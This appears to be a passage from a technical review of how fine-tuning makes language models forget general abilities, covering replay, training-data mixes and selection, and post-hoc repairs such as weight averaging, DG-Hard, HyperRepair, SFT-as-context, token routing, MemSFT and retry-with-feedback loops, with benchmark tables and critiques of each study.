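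The results were equally mixed when Tulu 3 replaced the whole legal dataset. The models lost slightly more ability in maths and reasoning, refused unsafe requests less reliably and followed instructions a little less well. But they coped better with rephrased questions, kept to output formats more reliably and left out less of the expected content. *CapTrack* concludes that changing the data alone does not reliably reduce forgetting.

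This result differs from the success of replay, probably because the two used different kinds of general data. Bethune and colleagues replayed text from the model's own pretraining. Tulu 3 covers general subjects, but its answers differ from those that Llama, Gemma and Qwen learned to give during their own instruction tuning. Training on them probably teaches the models another new way of answering, much as the OLMo text did in the Verilog experiment. *CapTrack* did not test this explanation directly.

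### A mix with too little instruction following

A mix can also leave out an important ability even when most of it is general. In *NebulaExp-8B*, ZTE's NebulaL0 Post-Training Team (2026) trained the pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base on 150,000 examples, of which 44,000 were maths, 17,000 were code and 89,000 were general text. The team set the proportions according to how much each kind of data raised benchmark scores. The table compares the resulting model with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model, run with its long reasoning mode switched off.

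| Test | Qwen's version | ZTE's mix | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, following instructions | 82.62 | 77.08 | −5.54 |
| LiveBench, varied tasks | 53.10 | 46.50 | −6.60 |
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 86.23 | 84.07 | −2.16 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 79.05 | 82.91 | +3.86 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 47.98 | 52.53 | +4.55 |
| MATH-500, maths | 83.35 | 88.60 | +5.25 |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 29.17 | 44.17 | +15.00 |
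| AIME 2025, competition maths | 17.50 | 28.75 | +11.25 |
| AutoLogi, logic | 76.91 | 81.08 | +4.17 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 25.60 | 61.50 | +35.90 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 23.65 | 23.65 | 0.00 |
| Average | 55.01 | 60.99 | +5.98 |

The lower IFEval score, which the ZTE team calls an alignment tax, does not measure forgetting. Training started from the pretrained model, before Qwen's instruction tuning, so the table compares two ways of training the same model, not one model before and after. The average also overstates the benefit of ZTE's mix, because more than half of the gain comes from ZebraLogic. Without that test, the average gain is 3.0 points. The team warns that some of its general examples may resemble ZebraLogic puzzles.

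General text made up 59% of the mix, but the team had chosen it for reasoning rather than instruction following. A model trained on general text alone had the lowest IFEval score, 75.8%, compared with 76.5% for maths alone and 79.1% for code alone. When the team added instruction-following examples, the score rose to 82.26%, almost level with Qwen's version. Later mixes with more code and instruction examples also raised the coding score, to as much as 26.95%, but slightly lowered the average.

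The team reached 82.26% by changing the training mix rather than repairing the finished model, so the result shows that the gap was avoidable, but not that a model can recover an ability after losing it. The team also trained the finished model further with reinforcement learning on 53,000 tasks, 14,500 of which involved following instructions. This raised its IFEval score from 77.1% to 81.0%.

In another experiment, 7.1% of 100,000 training examples had answers that failed a correctness check. Removing them also raised the IFEval score, from 81.2% to 83.4%, which is higher than Qwen's version, with no dedicated instruction data. The AIME 2025 score rose from 22.1% to 29.2%, although that is only about two more of the 30 questions. The length of the examples mattered too. Training on the longest maths examples put the model 9.6 points above Qwen's version on AIME 2024 but 5.4 points below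 it on IFEval, while shorter examples preserved instruction following better.

The team had a similar problem with a separate reasoning model. A version trained only on maths scored 14.8% on LiveCodeBench. It often failed because it formatted its code so badly that the scoring program could not find it. Adding code examples largely solved the problem, and the team's best mix was 60% maths, 20% code and 20% science.

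### Training on fewer domain examples

Another approach is to leave out some of the domain data. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model on all the domain examples for one epoch and record how much each one would change the model's first and last layers. They then keep the examples for which the size of this change is most typical of the dataset. This removes many examples that are very easy for the model and others that are confusing or wrong.

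The method was tested on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with Chinese questions and answers about medicine, law and finance. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 65.2% on C-Eval. The table shows its C-Eval score after fine-tuning and GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 5, of its answers in the domain.

| Domain | C-Eval, all data | C-Eval, random half | C-Eval, selected half | Domain rating, all data | Domain rating, selected half |
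| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 11.3 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Law | 24.2 | 30.3 | 31.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Finance | 10.8 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Training on the selected half of the data gave better domain answers than training on the full dataset and caused less forgetting. But the model still lost between 34 and 44 points on C-Eval, so the method prevented only a small part of the loss. In law, training on a random half preserved C-Eval scores almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from using less data.

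Much of the drop in score probably came from answers in the wrong format. A score of 11% is well below chance on C-Eval's four-option questions, and after training on all the medical data, the model followed the instruction to choose one option only 23% of the time. Training on just 1,600 law examples lowered the model's score by 41 points. Such a large drop from so little data suggests that the training settings were aggressive, and gentler ones might have helped more than better data selection.

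### Effects on the domain task itself

Replay replaces some of the domain examples in each batch, but in Bethune and colleagues' runs, replay shares of up to 5% had little effect on how well the models learned the domain. When domain text was scarce, a little replay slightly improved domain learning by reducing overfitting, especially in small models.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found larger benefits from replay. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, maths or code. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed an estimated 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much maths or 1.09 times as much code to match fine-tuning with replay. They had tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for ordinary fine-tuning, so poor settings are unlikely to explain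 the difference.

Replay may keep the model from overfitting to a few noisy examples and slightly steady the first steps of training. It helped most when pretraining had included no data from the domain. In a related experiment, replay no longer helped when three quarters of the domain data had already appeared in pretraining.

Kotha and Liang then tried replay on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding general conversations improved the instruction-tuned version's accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% without replay. Adding English web text while training the pretrained version on Basque improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. The website experiment used another paper's training settings, so better settings might have achieved some of the same gain without replay.

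Choosing the general examples carefully can help further. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, start with 1,000 domain examples and add 9,000 from a general collection of 1.8 million. They score each candidate by how much it would move the same weights in the same direction as the domain examples:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} K(x_i, x_j)$$

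Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of domain examples, and $K$ is a simplified version of the quantity that determines how far training on one prompt changes the answer to another. Across medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks, training on the 1,000 domain examples alone raised Llama 3 8B's average score by 0.8 points, while adding the selected general examples raised it by 8.7. For Qwen3 8B, the gains were 0.9 and 5.1 points. Randomly chosen general examples also raised Llama's score, but by less.

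All these gains are on the domain tasks. They are a good reason to try replay, even if a developer doesn't care about other abilities, but they aren't evidence that the same data would prevent losses elsewhere. A method that selects general examples similar to the domain may well leave out examples of the abilities most at risk.

Replay also cannot fully make up for leaving domain data out of pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including domain data in pretraining still gave better results at every level of replay tested. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that models retain material better if it first appears during pretraining.

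### How much general data, and which

The 1% rule is a reasonable starting point for a developer who has the model's original pretraining text and mainly wants to preserve the model's knowledge. Raising the replay share to 5% also takes little extra compute. If the amount of domain training stays the same, a replay share of $p$ takes $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps, so a 5% share adds about 5% more steps and a 50% share doubles them. By Bethune and colleagues' formula, a 5% share would remove 92% of the avoidable rise in loss for scientific papers, compared with 75% for a 1% share.

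For instruction-tuned models, the right share of general data is much less certain, and the choice of examples seems to matter more. The examples should require the abilities the developer wants to keep, since reasoning texts did not teach ZTE's model to follow instructions. They should also be varied enough to avoid heavy repetition, and their answers should be correct. If the answers come from another model's training data, a KL penalty is safer than training the model to reproduce them.

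For example, the largest Qwen model in *CapTrack* became much worse in other languages after legal training. A developer could collect varied prompts in those languages, have the base model answer them, and add a KL penalty on the answers during legal training. This method combines results from separate experiments, mostly on much smaller models, so the developer would need to try several shares of these answers in the training data and measure both the legal gain and the decline in other languages.

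## Repairing the model after fine-tuning

Gentler training settings and replay help only before the developer has fine-tuned the model. Someone who downloads a model that is already fine-tuned, or who notices the damage late, needs model repair, which means changing or adding to the model to restore lost abilities. How hard this is depends on whether fine-tuning erased those abilities or the model still has them but fails to use them when it should.

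### Erased or suppressed?

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning often suppresses an ability without erasing it. On their account, a language model infers from the prompt which task it is facing, and fine-tuning skews this inference towards the task in the training data. In symbols, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \tau)$$

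where $\tau$ runs over the tasks that the prompt might be setting. Suppose that a model writes a correct request to a software tool 90% of the time when it takes the prompt for a tool task, and never when it takes it for a proof. If fine-tuning raises the chance of taking it for a proof from 2% to 95%, the model's score falls from 88% to 4.5%. Yet $p(y \mid x, \tau)$ has not changed, so the model is as good at writing tool requests as it ever was.

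Changing the prompt is one way to test whether an ability was lost or only suppressed. The weights stay the same, so any ability that returns must still have been in them. When Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages, making them less like the mostly English fine-tuning data, some of the suppressed abilities returned. Similarly, adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting in the coding models that surrounded their answers with programs. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure of forgetting can reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has.

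Zheng and colleagues (2025) call such losses "spurious forgetting". In their view, the skill survives, but fine-tuning has disrupted the model's "task alignment", roughly the link between a request and the skill it calls for. Proving that a skill is gone is harder, because another prompt might still bring it back when one fails.

### Goedel-Prover's lost tool use

Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, studied a much larger loss. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. After the supervised fine-tuning stage, the model had almost stopped calling tools, even when prompted to.

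Chung and colleagues tried to reverse this with a small number of traces, which are records of a model searching Lean's mathematical library and then writing a proof. No available model could produce good ones alone. Qwen3-32B searched well, but only 0.46% of its proofs passed Lean's check, while Goedel-Prover wrote good proofs and never searched. The researchers therefore combined the two:

1. Qwen3-32B worked on about 250,000 problems with access to the search tool.
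2. The researchers kept its searches and threw away its proofs.
3. Goedel-Prover wrote new proofs from the search results, and 21% of them passed.
4. The researchers kept a trace only if the proof passed and used at least one theorem that the search had found.

This left 18,000 traces. They picked 100 of these, favouring varied searches whose results the proof used, and trained Goedel-Prover on those 100 for 128 epochs. The table shows scores in per cent. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests function calling with everyday software such as weather services and databases. ProofNet and MiniF2F are sets of Lean problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

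| Model | Function calling | Making no call when no tool fits | ProofNet | MiniF2F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Goedel-Prover, SFT only | 4.6 | 95.8 | 21.5 | 84.0 |
| with 100 traces | 83.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 82.0 |
| with 18,000 traces | 80.2 | 49.2 | 28.0 | 85.2 |
| Goedel-Prover, SFT and RL | 18.1 | 91.3 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| with 100 traces | 85.8 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 83.2 |

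The hundred traces restored nearly all of the SFT model's function-calling ability. The model recovered a little less on a harder group of functions in the same test, where its score rose from 6.1% to 72.9%, compared with 81.9% for Qwen3-32B.

The repair had mixed effects on proofs. The SFT model solved 48 of the 186 ProofNet problems after the repair, up from 40, but 200 of the 244 MiniF2F problems, down from 205. The version with reinforcement learning also gained eight problems on ProofNet but lost 11 on MiniF2F, and larger sets of traces did not reverse that loss. The ProofNet gain does not mean that the model became better at proving things unaided, because 36 of the 48 proofs used a library theorem that the model had never named in its attempts without the search tool.

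### What the quick recovery proves

The best evidence that Goedel-Prover retained the ability to call tools is that the recovery extended to skills absent from the traces. The traces contain a hundred searches of a mathematical library, all made with a single tool that takes one line of text. Yet the SFT model's score also rose from 9.0% to 92.5% on questions that require choosing among several functions, and from 3.5% to 86.5% on questions that require several calls at once. The model is very unlikely to have learned these skills from scratch from those searches.

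Chung and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They argue that a model learning a new skill should benefit from more data, yet 18,000 traces worked no better than 100. But they trained for more epochs on the smaller set, so the model saw 12,800 examples from it, counting repeats, compared with 18,000 from the larger set. The result shows that the model needed little variety, but it may still have needed a lot of training. They also stress that the traces use XML for tool calls while the leaderboard uses JSON. However, the instructions in their own appendix ask for a JSON object between XML tags, so the formats overlap.

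The traces also contain tool calls written by Qwen3-32B, Goedel-Prover's base model. Training on them amounts to replay after fine-tuning has damaged the model, using text in the base model's own style. This may be why so few traces were enough.

The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is to train a model that had never learned to call tools on the same hundred traces. If that model also reached 80%, the quick recovery would not be evidence that any tool-calling ability had survived fine-tuning. Recovery through retraining is always weaker evidence of survival than recovery through a changed prompt, because training adds information to the weights.

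The recovery was also incomplete. When no available tool suited the request, Qwen3-32B correctly made no call 80% of the time, but the repaired model did so only 21.7% of the time. The specialist scored 95.8% before the repair only because it hardly called tools at all. Every trace contained a search, so the model learned to call a tool whenever it had one. Chung and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the right choice is to make no call, but they did not test this.

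Even so, the case for suppression is fairly strong here. In *CapTrack*, preference training revived Llama's instruction following, which also suggests suppression. A developer whose specialist model has lost a skill should try a short round of training on that skill before starting again from the pretrained model with a new data mix, as ZTE's team did to improve instruction following.

### Averaging the weights

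Other repairs involve no further training of the specialist. The simplest is to average its weights with the base model's:

$$W = \alpha W_{base} + (1-\alpha) W_{ft}$$

Averaging requires the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models but no data, and the averaged model runs exactly as fast as the original. The developer only has to choose $\alpha$, the base model's share of the average.

The one-weight model from the discussion of replay shows why averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can work. Ordinary fine-tuning moves $w$ from 0 to 1. An equal average puts it at 0.5, which removes three quarters of the damage to general ability and gives up only a quarter of the domain gain. But this depends on the loss being smooth and bowl-shaped between the two models. If their weights are far apart, the averaged model may perform badly on every task.

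Weight averaging failed for Goedel-Prover. Chung and colleagues blended the SFT model with Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%, using SLERP, a variant of averaging that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. As Qwen's share rose, tool calls came back but proof scores fell, and no blend did well at both. Blends with a small share of Qwen mentioned tools, but only blends with a much larger share could call them.

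Harmon and colleagues got no better results with three other 7-billion-parameter models. Mixing even a little of the base model into Qwen2.5-Coder or OpenThinker3 made them worse, OpenThinker3 severely so. The original OpenThinker improved slightly overall but also lost a moderate number of correct answers. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models' weights had moved too far from the base model's. They also note that successful merges in earlier work often combined eight or more models, not two.

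Averaging gave better results where fine-tuning was lighter. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned two small models on single tasks, such as medical exam questions or yes-or-no reading questions, and averaging undid about three quarters of the damage. Wang and colleagues got intermediate results when they blended Qwen3-14B with its biology LoRA version. Some blends were reasonable compromises, but none came close to keeping both the biology and the general scores. On MedCalc, averaging preserved general ability but made the model much worse at the clinical calculations.

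Averaging is still worth trying first, because testing each value of $\alpha$ requires only an evaluation. The developer should choose $\alpha$ on different questions from those used to report the result, for the same reason as with checkpoints.

### Removing the noise from the update

Averaging shrinks every part of the fine-tuning update equally. Abro and Tahir try to remove only the harmful part. They assume that the update to each weight matrix is a useful change concentrated in a few directions, plus random noise that comes from the many small training steps and is spread over all directions. The training loss does not penalize this noise, which may disturb other abilities.

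Their method, DG-Hard, treats one weight matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the update, $\Delta$.
2. Break $\Delta$ into separate directions with a singular value decomposition, which gives each direction a strength, called its singular value.
3. Find the median singular value. For a square matrix, multiply it by 2.858 to get a threshold.
4. Set every singular value at or below the threshold to zero, rebuild the update from the rest, and add it to the base weights.

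Suppose the singular values are 9, 4, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The median is 1, so the threshold is 2.858 times 1, and the method keeps only the directions with singular values 9 and 4. The multiplier comes from random-matrix theory. In a large $n \times n$ matrix of pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, practically no singular value exceeds $2\sigma\sqrt n$. Gavish and Donoho showed that the best cut-off for recovering a signal from such noise is slightly higher, at about $2.309\sigma\sqrt n$. Estimating $\sigma$ from the median singular value turns this cut-off into about 2.858 times the median.

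Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons, rose by at least 3 points in 55, and changed by less than 3 points in 41. The table compares the two repairs.

| Measure, in % | DG-Hard | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the losses repaired | 80.9 | 76.3 |
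| Share of the gains on other tests kept | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Unchanged tests that stayed unharmed | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuned model's score on its own task kept | 97.3 | 97.5 |

DG-Hard's main advantage is that it keeps more of the accidental gains. This matters because any method can repair losses by moving the model back towards the base model. The pruning method FAPM, for example, repaired 86.9% of the losses but kept only 77.8% of the score on the trained task and none of the accidental gains.

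The last row of the table shows how much of the fine-tuned score was kept, not how much of the improvement, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If fine-tuning raised a score from 70% to 80%, keeping 97.3% of the new score would bring it down to 77.8% and lose over a fifth of the improvement.

The choice between DG-Hard and averaging also depends on the model. On a combined measure of general and trained-task scores, DG-Hard did best on six of the seven Qwen tasks, but averaging did best on four of the seven Llama tasks. Averaging also repaired the worst case slightly better. After training on medical questions, Qwen's score on school maths had fallen from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard brought it back to about 82% and averaging to about 86%.

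DG-Hard also restored some of the model's safety training without using any safety data. Llama refused 88.0% of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, 75.5% afterwards, and 84.0% after the repair.

The method takes minutes on one GPU for models of this size, needs no data, and doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model. But it assumes that the damage is in the weak directions, which may not be true. As Abro and Tahir acknowledge, earlier work traced forgetting in LoRA models to a few strong new directions, which DG-Hard would keep. The method also removes nothing from a rank-16 LoRA update to a large matrix, because only 16 of the update's singular values are above zero, so the median and the threshold are both zero.

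### A correction that switches on and off

An averaged or filtered model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it always has to balance domain skill against general ability. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the specialist's weights alone and add a small side network that corrects it only when the prompt calls for general ability. For a prompt $x$, the corrected internal state just before the model chooses a token is

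$$h_{repaired} = h + \lambda(x)\, h_{side}$$

where $h$ is the specialist's own state and $h_{side}$ is the correction. The gate, $\lambda(x)$, lies between 0 and 1. It should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for domain prompts. At exactly 0, the specialist answers as if the side network did not exist.

Training a side network for every new specialist would be expensive, so HyperRepair learns to generate them:

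1. The developer collects several specialists fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and trains a side network for each. General questions with answers teach it the correction. General and domain prompts, without answers, teach it when to open the gate.
2. The developer runs each specialist on 150 general prompts and records how far its internal states differ, on average, from the pretrained model's at every layer. This record is the specialist's fingerprint.
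3. Another network, the hypernetwork, learns to turn a fingerprint into the weights of the matching side network.
4. For a new specialist, the developer computes the fingerprint and runs the hypernetwork once. This takes no domain examples and no further training.

The main test used two base models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each, the hypernetwork was trained on nine specialists and then repaired three that were not used in training. These three sorted contract clauses, recognised spoken commands or answered questions about a passage. The six repaired models kept 99.5% of their average domain score and reached 93.4% of the pretrained models' average score on 15 general tests.

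The 93.4% figure overstates the method's effect, because the specialists were already at about 82% before the repair. HyperRepair closed roughly 62% of the gap. The average also combines two very different results. The table gives average scores in per cent, calculated from the separate test scores.

| Model and tests | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 12 tests with given answer options | 65.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 |
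| Qwen, maths and coding | 53.1 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama, 12 tests with given answer options | 62.7 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama, maths and coding | 34.7 | 5.8 | 17.2 |

On multiple-choice tests, the repaired Qwen models scored slightly higher than the original. The side networks had been trained on general questions with answers, so they probably added new skill at such tests, and this gain offsets other losses in the average score. On tests that required a written-out solution, much of the loss remained, and Llama recovered to only half of its original score. All the base models had only been pretrained, so the experiment did not test whether HyperRepair can restore an assistant's tendency to follow instructions.

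The gate seems to matter, because keeping it fully open for Qwen raised general scores further but lowered domain scores. The hypernetwork matters less. A single side network shared by all the Qwen specialists scored only 2.2 points lower on the general tests, out of a total improvement of about 7 points, and did not lower domain scores. A developer with a few specialists to repair might do nearly as well with one shared side network.

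The side network runs at every token but should add little computation, because it has only about 10 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model. Most of the work is in first collecting and repairing the specialist models used to train the hypernetwork, which the developer has to do again for each new pretrained model.

### Letting the base model write the final answer

A developer who still has the base model still has its abilities, but the difficulty is combining them with the specialist's. Tang and colleagues, whose nutrition models answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate, propose a simple method they call SFT-as-context. The specialist answers the request first. The base model then receives the request, the specialist's answer and an instruction to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

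They tried this with all 19 pairs of base and fine-tuned models in their study. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Models and ability | Base model | Specialist | SFT-as-context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: competition problems | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Maths: obeying instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Maths: obeying instructions while solving a problem | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
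| Coding: programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Coding: obeying instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Coding: answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition: recognising that a query is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The base model keeps most of the specialist's improvement because checking and rewriting a solution is much easier than finding one. It also ignores the specialist's bad answers fairly well. In one pair of nutrition models, the base model put 37% of its attention on the specialist's answer when the query was about food and 15% when it was not.

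Giving a model a second attempt at the problem does not explain the result. When the base model received its own first answer instead of the specialist's, its nutrition estimates were as poor as before. When the specialist received its own answer, it still replied in the wrong language and invented estimates for queries unrelated to food.

The largest remaining loss is in maths problems with formatting rules, where small base models often copied the final result and left out the words or sections the user had asked for. The average gap to the base model was 7.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 for the 32-billion-parameter models.

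The method only passes text from one model to another, so the model that writes the final answer can be a closed commercial one. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 on English meal descriptions, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. Gemini's error fell to 14.1 when its prompt included Qwen's answers.

This approach requires generating a second full answer to every request, and the user has to wait for the specialist model to finish before the final reply begins. In Jan Leike's terms, it replaces a loss of performance with a computing tax of roughly 100%.

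### Choosing a model for each token

In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) run the base model and the fine-tuned specialist side by side and train a small router to decide which to use at each token. They first run both models over the domain training data and mark the tokens that only the specialist predicts correctly. The router learns to recognise these places from the base model's internal state. During generation, it produces a score between 0 and 1, smoothed over recent tokens. Below 0.35 the base model chooses the next token, above 0.65 the specialist does, and in between the method blends their probabilities.

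With Llama 3.1 8B and a maths specialist that Ki and colleagues had trained themselves, the router method scored 60.4% on maths, against 54.9% for the specialist alone. It averaged 62.8% on three general tests, close to the base model's 63.4% and far above the specialist's 48.9%. Part of the maths gain comes from using two models, because an equal blend at every token also beat the specialist, scoring 59.4%. But the equal blend averaged only 56.4% on the general tests, so it is the router that protects general ability.

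The router worked less well with a stronger specialist. OpenMath2, which had the largest loss in Harmon and colleagues' results, scored 85.4% on maths by itself and 73.0% with the router. The base model wrote tokens that the specialist would have handled better, and over a quarter of the specialist's improvement disappeared.

MemSFT, which Wang and colleagues proposed as a cure for the alignment tax, also mixes two models at each token, but it never fine-tunes the main model. Instead, a separate language model, called the memory, learns the domain knowledge. For every token of every answer in the domain data, the researchers store the token and the internal state of a language model just before it. To train the memory, they find the stored states most similar to the current one and look up the tokens that followed. The memory learns to match the distribution of these tokens as well as the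 single correct token. In the contract-law example, it might learn that "exchanged", "given" and "promised" are all reasonable.

A router then sets the memory's share, $\lambda_t$, at each token:

$$p = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{base} + \lambda_t\, p_{memory}$$

It learns from a mix of domain and general examples, and a small extra loss term pushes $\lambda_t$ up on the domain examples and down on the general ones.

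On the biology data, SFT raised Qwen3-14B's domain score from 6.6 to 41.2 but cut its general average from 83.2% to 51.8%. MemSFT reached 42.9 on biology and 83.6% on the general tests. It uses a learned router to vary the memory's share within an answer, and keeping that share fixed gave worse results. With the share fixed at $\lambda = 0.1$, the biology score did not improve, and at $\lambda = 0.7$ it reached 29.7 while the general average fell to 44.3%. In one answer about ground velocities, the router gave the memory an average share of 0.99 for the numbers in the result and 0.20 for ordinary connecting words.

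The gain is smaller in law, where the base model was already fairly good. MemSFT raised Qwen3-14B's score from 49.8 to 56.5. LoRA reached about the same score but lowered the general average by 13.5 points, while MemSFT left it unchanged. Gentler training settings might have reduced the losses from SFT and LoRA in these comparisons.

The table sets out what each of these designs needs and what it gives up.

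| | SFT-as-context | Token routing (CPR) | MemSFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | None, only a written instruction for each domain | Domain examples for the router | Domain examples for the memory, plus about 15,000 general ones for the router |
| Works with an existing specialist | Yes | Yes | No, it trains a memory instead |
| Cost of each answer | Two full answers, one after the other | 1.40 to 1.44 times the specialist's time | An extra model of up to 8 billion parameters at every token |
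| Average general ability lost | 2.2 points | At most 0.6 points | At most 0.1 points |
| Domain improvement lost | About 8% | None with the researchers' own specialists, 26% and 47% with two public ones | At most about 3%, compared with SFT |

The general tests differ between the columns, so small differences in the losses mean little. Ki and colleagues' main figures come from multiple-choice tests, which tend to show the least forgetting, while the other two studies include tests of instruction following.

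MemSFT adds proportionally less computation at run time when the main model is larger. An 8-billion-parameter memory roughly doubles the computation per token for a main model of the same size but increases it by only a quarter for one with 32 billion parameters. Smaller memories need less computation but also learn less. With a 1.7-billion-parameter memory, the biology score was 30.4.

Wang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning four Qwen3 models on the biology data would take 41 billion billion operations, while MemSFT would take 9 billion billion because all four models can share one memory. But training the memory alone takes as much computing as fully fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model, so a developer with a single small model would need more computing for MemSFT than for SFT. Models can also share a memory only if they split text into the same tokens.

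### Requests that need both models

Many developers could manage with the simpler method of sending each request to either the base model or the specialist. With a LoRA specialist, this uses little extra memory because switching off the added matrices restores the base model. This method works as long as the developer can tell domain requests from general ones and few requests need both kinds of ability.

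Some requests do need both, such as a meal description in Spanish from a user who wants a reply in Spanish. On descriptions in languages other than English, Tang and colleagues' base models had an average error of 85.6. The specialists had an error of 59.6 but hardly ever replied in the right language, so neither model handles these requests well alone. SFT-as-context had an error of 63.6 and used the right language 73.7% of the time, nearly as often as the base models. Wang and colleagues tested domain and general questions separately, so it is less clear how well MemSFT would handle such a request. If these requests are common, a second answer is probably worth generating.

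## When a second attempt makes up for a worse first one

A developer can also leave the fine-tuned model as it is and repair its answers. In answer repair, a program checks the model's answer and, if the check fails, returns the error to the model, which tries again. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a core part of AI coding tools. The tool runs the new code and sends any compiler error or failed test back to the model until the code passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

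Most studies of forgetting score only the first attempt. A specialist model that surrounds its answer with unwanted text may well fix this after an error message, so people who always allow a second attempt might hardly notice the loss.

### Two attempts in numbers

Let $p$ be the first-pass accuracy and $r$ the recovery rate, the share of failed tasks that the model solves at the second attempt. The share solved after two rounds is

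$$S = p + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's accuracy on a set of programming tasks from 80% to 78%, and that on a second attempt both versions solve 30% of the tasks they failed. The base model then reaches 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 86%, and the fine-tuned model reaches 78 + 0.3 × 22 = 84.6%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. When both models solve the same fraction $r$ of their failed tasks, a second attempt multiplies the gap by $1-r$, so the gap disappears only if both models solve every task they failed.

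To match the base model after a second attempt, the fine-tuned model has to recover 8 of its 22 points of failures, or about 36%. Suppose that in every 100 tasks it fails the same 20 as the base model and two new ones. If it recovers six of the old failures, as the base model does, it must also recover both new ones. If it misses either new one, it must recover more of the old failures than the base model does.

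How much a second attempt helps depends on the kind of mistake. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair their Python code. They fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of failures in which the code ran and gave the wrong result. If fine-tuning mainly causes formatting errors, repair could remove most of the loss, but an error message will seldom supply a fact the model has forgotten.

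If a second attempt fixes the same share of first-attempt failures for both models on every task, it also shrinks the gain on the domain task, by the same factor as the loss elsewhere. It therefore doesn't change the share of a user's questions that must come from the domain for fine-tuning to help overall.

### Better first attempts and fewer repairs

*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, November 2026) reports first-pass accuracy and recovery for several fine-tuned versions of GLM-4.7-Flash. Each version attempted 26 C++ tasks four times, with a second round after test feedback. The table shows percentages, with the number of recovered failures in brackets.

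| Version | First round | After two rounds | Failures recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.9 | 17.3 | 15.7 (16 of 102) |
| SFT v5 | 23.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 (17 of 80) |
| Synth v1, also SFT | 36.5 | 46.2 | 15.2 (10 of 66) |
| Generalized C++, with RL | 45.2 | 61.5 | 29.8 (17 of 57) |
| Luna, a separate reference model | 24.0 | 64.4 | 53.2 (42 of 79) |

Synth v1 solved more tasks than SFT v5 in the first round but recovered a smaller share of its failures in the second, so its lead fell from 13.5 points to 6.7. Luna made up more ground, starting 21 points behind the best RL version and finishing 3 points ahead.

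The difference in recovery between the two SFT versions is only about one standard error, and the same 26 tasks recur in every trial, so it could easily be chance. The base model and Luna also had the original prompts, while the fine-tuned versions had prompts with extra details about the required interfaces, which the researchers took from the tests. Synth v1's prompts used a later edition of these details than SFT v5's. Better information in the prompt can raise the first score and leave fewer easy mistakes to repair, even if the model's abilities are the same.

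Kiecker and colleagues found that one coding tool's first repair increased the completion rate almost tenfold on average when they left the tests out of the first prompt, but by less than 5% when they included them.

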